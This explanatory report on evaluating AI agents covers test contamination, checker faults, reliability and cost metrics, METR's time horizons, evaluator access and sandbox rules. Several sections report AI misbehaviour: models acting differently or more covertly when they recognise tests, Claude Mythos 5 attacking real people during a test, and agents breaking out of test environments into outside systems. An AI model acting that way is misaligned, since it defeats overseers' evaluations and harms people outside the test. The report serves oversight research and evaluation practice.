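The 96% shows that an evaluator can't assume the model takes this test for real work. It doesn't show that the model was sure it was being tested, or that it behaved differently as a result. The figure also comes from a single test, and to interpret it, AISI would need to know how often the model has the same thought in real use. If the model also wondered in 90% of ordinary jobs whether it was being tested, the thought would hardly distinguish tests from real work.

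In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The measurement is biased, because every model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more realistic than others, whatever they contained. The models were also asked directly, so the results don't show whether they think about this while working.

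A model that doesn't mention a test may still have noticed it. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but said so in 2.3% of interactions.

#### Does recognition change behaviour?

Recognizing a test sometimes changes how a model behaves, though not always in the expected direction. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes earlier work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test. Evaluators worry about this result because it means a model may look safer in a test than it is.

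Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite gap. All six models they compared handled warnings and restrictions worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's objective moved its scores substantially, and giving it an incorrect objective moved them substantially in the opposite direction.

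This may help to explain a small experiment in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of its attempts at a task. When peralice added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line revealed both that the task was a test and what it measured, so the result doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen's. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

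Other results on the effects of test awareness are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports effects that vary in size and direction between models and are small or absent in some open-weight models. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, but cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about whether those choices were better or worse.

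To account for test awareness, evaluators can run the same task with and without cues that reveal it is a test, and report both results. They can't correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount. If they have records of real use, they can compare those too, as Hsu and Arnesen did. A small difference between two versions of a test is only weak reassurance, because the model may have recognised both as tests.

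Bad behaviour in a test still counts, even if the model says it thought everything was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI test. In replications, it often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

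### What the remedies achieve and what they cost

**Secret tasks** keep the answers out of the training data and off the web. OpenAI now recommends tasks that experts write privately. For public test sets, it recommends password protection and *canary strings*. These are distinctive pieces of text that help keep a test out of training data, but only if developers search for them and remove the test.

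Test tasks are harder to keep secret from developers of AI agents than from developers of robots. LAGR's courses stayed secret because a government group ran the tests on its own land. A closed AI model usually runs on its developer's computers, so testing it even once sends the tasks to those computers. Singh and colleagues point out that companies serving their own models could collect every Arena prompt sent to those models. An evaluator therefore needs an agreement that the developer won't keep the tasks, or has to treat them as no longer secret.

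Keeping test tasks secret also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. OpenAI's reviewers could find the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because they could read them. If the tasks had been secret, a developer whose correct solutions failed could not have proved that the solutions were correct. One compromise is to publish the tasks once they are retired, so that outsiders can at least find the mistakes then.

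**Fresh tasks** are the best protection against memorization, since a problem that didn't exist when a model was trained can't have been in its training data. However, scores on new tasks can't be compared directly with scores on old ones. Anyone who compared scores on Recht and colleagues' new pictures with scores on the old ones would have concluded that image recognition had got worse. Running a few old systems on each new test, as LAGR did with its baseline, shows how much harder the new test is. Fresh tasks also don't stop an agent from attacking the scoring program.

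**Changing the venue** discourages teams from tuning to one site. DARPA's underground contests pushed teams to build robots that could handle mines, stairs and caves. For an agent, a new venue could be a different programming language, a company's private code or a machine without internet access. However, it is hard to say why a ranking changes with the venue. RoboColosseum's policies ranked differently across robots and across tracks, which could reflect overfitting or real differences in what each policy is good at.

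**Limits on submissions** reduce the advantage of picking the best score, but don't remove it. Singh and colleagues suggest letting each company test at most three variants at a time. By the formula above, testing three identical copies instead of 27 would cut the average gain from about 21 rating points to nine. Their other proposal, a ban on withdrawing scores, is better because readers could see how many variants a company tried and how much their scores varied. Neither rule works for a test that developers can download, since they can make all their attempts privately and submit once.

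Blind judging prevents only favouritism. Chatbot Arena's voters didn't know which models they were judging, but companies could still choose among 27 variants. In most agent tests a program does the scoring, so testers have no votes to bias. They still decide which scaffold to use, how much time to allow and which failed runs to repeat, and they can write these decisions down before the first run.

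## Choosing what to measure, in robots and in AI agents

Secret tasks and honest testers don't help if the score measures the wrong thing. People who test robots have used at least six different measures, and each one hid something or gave teams an incentive that the organisers may not have wanted.

| Measure | Example | What it hid or encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | RoboCup@Home's first two years | Hid how far a robot got before it failed |
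| Partial progress | RoboChallenge's stage points | Gave half marks to a policy that never opened the drawer |
| Time | Cybathlon's races | Hid how much of the speed came from the pilot |
| Human help | DARPA's 2015 finals, which penalised lifting a fallen robot but not remote control | Encouraged teams to rely on well-drilled operators |
| Biomechanical measures | BenchBalance's sway angle | Hid the difference between good balance and bent knees |
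| Judges' preference | RoboArena's paired comparisons | Hid how often either robot succeeded |

Agent testers face most of the same choices, and they depend much more on automatic scoring.

### Checkers that get it wrong

A checking program can pass bad work or fail good work. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) looked for both errors in ten popular benchmarks, using the Agentic Benchmark Checklist they introduce in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. In seven of the ten, an agent could pass without the ability being tested or fail despite having it, and in seven the checking program didn't reliably show whether the agent had done the task.

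One of the ten, τ-bench, has an agent handle customer requests for an airline. Some requests are impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. The checker marks these tasks as passed if the booking database hasn't changed. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on GPT-4o.

OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary desktop software, had the opposite fault. Its checkers looked for particular elements on live websites, and by 2025 changes to those websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section. Zhu and colleagues say that this lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points. That figure is better read as an upper limit, because the agent would have lost that much only if it would otherwise have solved all 13 broken tasks (28% of the section).

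Both faults are easy to check for. Zhu and colleagues recommend using an automatic solver to show that each task can be solved. A do-nothing agent is also useful, because any points it earns are points the test gives for no work. Evaluators need to repeat both checks before each round of tests, because tasks that work at release can break later, as happened with OSWorld. Robot testers have less need of a do-nothing entry, because a robot that stands still rarely completes a physical task such as opening a drawer.

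### Success at what price

DARPA gave every team in its AI Cyber Challenge the same budget, but many agent leaderboards ignore spending. Kapoor and Stroebl plotted accuracy against cost for 2025 models and found that the most expensive one was among the best choices for its price on only one of nine benchmarks. On a web-browsing benchmark, two agents differed in accuracy by two percentage points, but one cost $171 to test and the other $1,577.

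A small gain in accuracy can be very expensive. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, o4-mini solved 27% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 30% at about five times the cost. Suppose for illustration that o4-mini costs $1 per task. A hundred tasks then cost $100 with o4-mini and give 27 successes, while GPT-5 costs $500 and gives 30. The three extra successes cost $133 each, compared with less than $4 each for the first 27. A drug company might gladly pay that much for an extra success, but someone sorting receipts probably wouldn't.

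These models are old and their prices are out of date. The price of o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release. Evaluators should therefore record how many tokens an agent used as well as the bill, so that readers can recalculate the cost later.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that handles refunds has to get the same kind of request right all day. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed is

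$$P(\text{all } k \text{ succeed}) = p^k$$

If each attempt has an 80% chance of success, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, while the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is over 99.999%. Researchers write the first measure as pass^*k* and the second as pass@*k*.

The 17% also depends on every task being equally hard for the agent. An agent that always solves four tasks out of five and never solves the fifth has the same 80% average, but it gets all eight attempts right on 80% of the tasks. Real agents fall between these two cases, so evaluators can't calculate dependability from an average score and have to repeat the tasks.

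*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) did this with 507 business tasks and 20 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of its attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded in all 20 attempts on about one task in 50,000, but it did so on 47% of them. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but only 18% in all 20 attempts. It might suit a researcher looking for one good proof, but it would be a poor choice for a refund department, which needs to handle requests correctly every time.

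Dependability has improved more slowly than accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 and found only small gains in overall reliability. The study covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each, so other agents may do better. Many models also remained sensitive to the wording of an instruction. Customers word the same request differently, so a test of dependability should include rephrased requests as well as exact repeats.

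### Would the user accept the work?

A correct result may still not be good enough to use. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, studied code changes that agents wrote for the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in 2024 and 2025. It found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests (METR, 2026). An agent that scored 60% might therefore have produced acceptable changes for only about 30% of the problems. METR doesn't treat this as a fundamental limit, because the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

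In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) announced a benchmark that the coding company Cognition built around the maintainer's decision. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a change in version 1.1 has to pass hidden tests and meet criteria written by maintainers, such as not breaking other features and following the project's conventions. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%, in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published that November. Written criteria make grading more consistent than asking a maintainer each time, but they cover only the objections that maintainers thought of beforehand.

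The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to freelance work such as architecture, animation and data analysis. It includes 240 projects, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the score as the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good.

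When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026 the best score was 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The test has 240 projects, so Fable 5.2's lead of about 20 points is too large to be due to chance.

This is much stronger evidence of useful work than a score on programming puzzles, but it doesn't mean that agents can do 41% of a freelancer's job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Clients often change their minds halfway through a project. A client who hires Fable 5.2 also has to find out which 59% of projects fall short, and the score doesn't include that work.

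### Measuring tasks in human working time

METR also measures agents by the length of the tasks they can do. It times skilled people on each task, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In the form used by METR (2026) in a note on its statistical choices, the curve is equivalent to

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the time a person needs, *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. With *h* at 40 hours and *β* at 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on ten-hour tasks. For 99% success, the tasks would have to take a person only about 24 minutes. The horizon refers to the person's time, and agents usually finish much faster.

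Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

Critics mainly object that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Most of the tasks are self-contained, with instructions a newcomer could follow and a result a program can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the task length estimated from METR's measure is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

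METR agrees with much of this. In a reply to critics, one of the measure's creators wrote that a horizon of a given number of hours doesn't mean that people can hand over all tasks of that length, and that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. For example, METR (2026) gives a 2025 model a horizon of two minutes for making coffee. The reply defends the trend in horizons more than their absolute lengths. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this emphasis. It found that uncertainty about the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

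The reply is convincing about the speed of progress on tasks like METR's, but it gives an employer little help in deciding what to delegate. Naam partly extrapolated the METR-based estimates from another index, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a factor of 33 is far too large for errors in the human times to explain. An agent may well complete a week-long programming task with a clear goal but still need help with an afternoon's work in a real office.

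METR's new tests include some work that calls for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Partial credit for agents

Progress scores are most useful when nearly every attempt fails, as in RoboChallenge's drawer test.

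But a half-finished task can be worse than one never started. A robot that reaches a drawer and doesn't open it leaves the kitchen as it was, but an agent that cancels a customer's old phone contract and then fails to start the new one leaves the customer without phone service. A stage-by-stage score would give that agent half marks, and would give nothing to an agent that noticed the problem and stopped before cancelling.

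Stage points also presuppose that a task will be done in particular steps. A robot has to reach a handle before it can pull it, but an agent can often solve a problem in a way its testers didn't expect. Evaluators can avoid penalising unexpected solutions by giving points for useful results, such as a correct table in an unfinished report, instead of for steps. They should give no points for a result that leaves the user worse off.

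### Recording human help

A score needs a record of who helped. In the Subterranean Challenge, a robot contest, MARBLE's total didn't show how much its human supervisor had contributed.

Counting interventions isn't enough to evaluate an AI agent. METR's reply to critics notes that an agent which needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, which take a person longer to sort out. If one agent needs six two-minute corrections and another needs three ten-minute corrections, the second looks twice as independent by that count but takes up 30 minutes of someone's time instead of 12.

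Evaluators should therefore record how many minutes people spend on instructions, corrections and checking, and what they do in that time, because giving a hint about where to look is different from writing the difficult part of a program. Publishing results both with and without assistance also helps. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when it works alone.

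### Counting harm

Repeated runs, separate progress scores and records of human help all work for agents as well as robots. Agent evaluations need to pay more attention to harm than most robot testbeds did, because the harm can be harder to notice. A tester sees a robot knock over a glass, but if an agent deletes a file while completing its task perfectly, it could be a month before anyone notices.

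Kapoor and Stroebl found agents using the wrong credit card to book flights. They also point out that web benchmarks give the same score, zero, to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a customer's card details. Zhu and colleagues recommend detecting such side effects by checking parts of the system that the task shouldn't change. This is fairly easy in software, because an evaluator can compare every file before and after the run. The evaluator needs a separate log for messages and payments that leave the test system.

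Averages can hide serious harm as well. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score as

$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity}$$

with a severity of 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a minor violation in 20% of its tasks scores 0.95. One that does something disastrous in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99, which looks better. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall reliability average so that good results elsewhere can't mask rare disasters, but the safety score has the same problem within itself. Evaluators should report the number of serious violations separately.

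Even if an agent causes no serious harm during a test, the test must include many tasks to show that such harm is rare. An agent that causes serious harm in 1% of its tasks has about a 74% chance of causing none in 30 independent tasks, and still has about a 5% chance of causing none in 300.

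## Who runs the tests: independence, access, money and safety

Whoever runs a test decides which failures to investigate and what to publish. In LAGR, government staff ran the teams' code on government robots, so the teams had little control over either decision. Most of the strongest AI models run only on computers their developers control, so an outside evaluator needs the developers' cooperation to test them. The evaluator also needs money and a place to run an agent without endangering others.

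### What evaluators may see

METR's access to AI companies grew quickly in 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a one-month pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR could use the companies' top internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team access much like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and can publish its findings without a company veto. But Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

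The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by agreement with their developers and can get versions that ordinary customers can't. In a 2026 hacking test, it ran Claude Mythos 5 without the filters that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, as Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With the filters on, AISI couldn't have told whether an attack failed because of the model or the filters.

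The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also relies on voluntary agreements. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. CAISI doesn't need permission to test models that anyone can download, and it tested several of DeepSeek's in 2025.

A company can end a voluntary agreement, or grant access so close to a launch that the results come too late. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the legal power to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this power to check compliance when documents aren't enough, or to investigate serious risks. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access.

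### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes reports on the dangers of its own models and has asked METR to review several of them. The August 2026 report covers the period up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic used that report to raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

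Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about this risk, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that unnoticed, severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

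Their reason affects how long the conclusion will hold. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is misaligned, able to cause one, and not stopped in time:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{misaligned}) \times P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{not stopped})$$

where each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold. With made-up values of 10%, 2% and 50%, the risk is 0.1%. If the next model is ten times as likely to be able to cause a catastrophe, the risk rises to 1%, even though alignment and monitoring are no worse. A judgement that rests on limited abilities therefore needs renewing with every stronger model.

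Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't check its claims by testing the models or searching the monitoring logs. But that version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

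Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers say its feedback led only to minor changes. A veto is still a problem because readers can't count the reviews a company has blocked, much as visitors to Chatbot Arena couldn't see the variants that companies had withdrawn. After its first review of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR acknowledged that its practices wouldn't stand up to a developer trying to game the process.

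METR has also relied on evidence that isn't available before a release. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Evaluators don't have that evidence for unreleased models, such as "Model 2" in the August report.

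#### More access, less to publish

In November METR published two assessments based on much greater access, including extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

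Readers could see METR's whole argument in October, when METR had seen little of the evidence. METR had seen far more by November, but readers had to take much of it on trust. METR secured the right to say when redactions mattered to its findings, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had argued in September for publishing as much evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators.

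LAGR could give every team complete logs because the next course was always new. An AI company's research methods stay useful to competitors for longer, so Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. That reason would be easier to accept if a second evaluator, whom Anthropic hadn't chosen, could read the full version and confirm that the redactions didn't hide unfavorable findings.

### Checking that the tested model is the deployed one

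RoboChallenge can't tell which model is controlling its robots. An evaluator of AI agents has a similar problem if it tests a model before release and the company later serves something else under the same name. An evaluator working inside the company could check with a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters even one digit of the file:

1. The evaluator calculates the hash of the model file it is testing.
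2. At random times after release, the company's servers calculate the hash of the file they are using to answer customers.
3. A security chip in each server signs the result, so that the company can't simply type in the expected code.
4. The evaluator compares the two hashes.

The company can share a hash of the model's files without revealing the model, and a matching hash shows that the files are identical. But if a host stores the model's numbers less precisely, the hash changes, even when the model behaves almost the same. The evaluator then has to test each stored version separately.

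Evaluators outside the company can buy access under an ordinary customer's name and repeat some of the tests. They can detect a large change this way, but as with robots, a ten-percentage-point difference in success rate can take hundreds of attempts to detect.

A deployed system also includes filters, instructions and a scaffold, and these can differ even when the model is the same. The Next Web reports that Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but didn't run them on its contractors' chats until April 2026. The model's hash would have been the same in both settings, so the evaluator also needs to check which safeguards are on for which users.

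### Europe's public test sites

The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities let companies test AI products in realistic conditions before selling them. Four facilities started in January 2023, one each for manufacturing, healthcare, farming and food, and cities. They have a combined budget of more than €220 million over five years, and the EU and its member states share the cost.

The facilities accept software as well as robots. An agent that manages hospital beds could fit into TEF-Health, which also tests exoskeletons, but a general coding agent has no obvious place in any of the four networks. They exist to help developers bring products to market, so they are a poor model for an evaluator that has to publish unwelcome results. Their five-year grants end around the end of 2027, and they will then need new grants or enough paying customers. EUROBENCH doesn't seem to have solved the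 same problem.

Article 84 of the AI Act requires the Commission to designate at least one *Union AI testing support structure* to help the authorities that enforce the law. These bodies are to test AI systems for national authorities, develop new methods of analysis and give independent technical advice. The article covers AI systems in general, so authorities could request a test of a software agent, but a developer couldn't book one to improve its product. The article sets no budget or deadline for the designation.

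### Who pays

Every way of paying for tests gives somebody a reason to influence them.

| Source of support | Example | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and donations | METR | The evaluator may favour questions that interest its donors |
| Fees from developers | EUROBENCH's plan after its grant | A strict evaluator may lose customers |
| Exchange of testing work | RoboArena's credits | Evaluators may test their own policy's rivals, and careless work earns the same credit |
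| Company sponsorship | RoboChallenge, built by Dexmal's staff | The sponsor may choose tests that suit its own products |
| State funding | UK AISI, LAGR | The government may want its own programmes to look successful |

Paid operators, such as RoboColosseum's, have less reason to favour a policy than developers do, but the sponsor who pays their wages could still influence them.

METR relies mostly on donations. It says it hasn't accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. In late 2025, it estimated that each of its main areas of work could make good use of about $5 million in the following year (METR, 2025). That is a small sum for a large AI company, so refusing the companies' money is a greater sacrifice for METR than paying it would be for them.

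METR accepts a lot of free use of AI companies' models. An evaluator that loses a donor could find another, but only Anthropic can give it access to an unreleased Claude. METR also receives money from AISI and has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. In August 2026 Anthropic planned to have METR review several incidents, one of which had happened in AISI's testing, so METR would have been examining the work of one of its donors. METR's policy is to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove.

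Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include holding no equity in the company they assess. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that money isn't the only tie. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to step aside.

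METR's criticism of Anthropic's monitoring is some evidence that these ties don't prevent METR from criticizing the company. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. A finding that forced Anthropic to delay a release would be stronger evidence of METR's independence.

### Keeping the test site safe

A test site can protect people from a robot arm with barriers, a stop button and a trained supervisor, because the arm can only hit things near it. An agent with internet access can connect to computers all over the world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how several agents under test got into real outside systems that year.

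Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and resumed them with new rules, which it sets out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It asks evaluators who use models with reduced safeguards to:

- run the agent in a sealed environment, normally without internet access, and check the seal before every evaluation
- have the model itself try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision
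- confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when it isn't
- tell the agent which targets and actions are allowed
- monitor its reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if it breaks the rules

Under the rules, evaluators should also write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the second statement is false, an agent may conclude that the real websites it finds are part of the simulation.

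Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. This is risky because evaluators run such tests thousands of times. If an agent escapes in one run out of 10,000, the chance of at least one escape over 20,000 independent runs is about 86%. A monitor that stops 95% of escapes cuts this chance to about 10%, as long as it doesn't fail in the same situations as the test environment's configuration.

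In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests. These changes make the tests safer but less realistic, since many agents need the internet for their ordinary work. Evaluators can use saved copies of websites for some tasks. For tests that need the live internet, Anthropic says it will work with evaluators to find out whether they can reliably stop a run that goes out of bounds.

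The outside review was useful before METR had read anything. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found that its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which included another incident.

Evaluators also have to protect themselves, because they may hold secret tasks and have access to unreleased models. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

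### Should outside testing be compulsory?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September 2026 and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges replied that a bank can't send its supervisor away, whereas Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. Gyges also thought that METR had too few staff for the job.

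In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law for the leading AI developers. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

A law would answer Gyges's strongest objection, because a company could no longer withdraw access at will. It would also stop companies from gaining an advantage over competitors by refusing tests. It wouldn't by itself give evaluators more staff or better methods. It would have to specify who chooses the evaluators, because lenient ones will tend to get more work if each company can pick its own.

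Critics also distrust the companies' role in writing the rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to control. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), written in October about an earlier draft bill that had leaked from Anthropic, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the bill was clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. Another critic, Nathan Calvin, thought the bill seemed to make it very hard for the government to block a company's AI systems.

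These criticisms are stronger reasons to examine who drafts the law and what it replaces than to leave testing voluntary. Cotra's concern is harder to address by redrafting the law. She supports common safety standards in the long run, but argues that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A compulsory pass mark could therefore make a weak test look like proof of safety.

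NIST's tests for rescue robots became standards only after trials at competitions and training sites. Lawmakers could follow a similar order with AI agents, first requiring access and publication, then setting pass marks only when different evaluators can get similar results.
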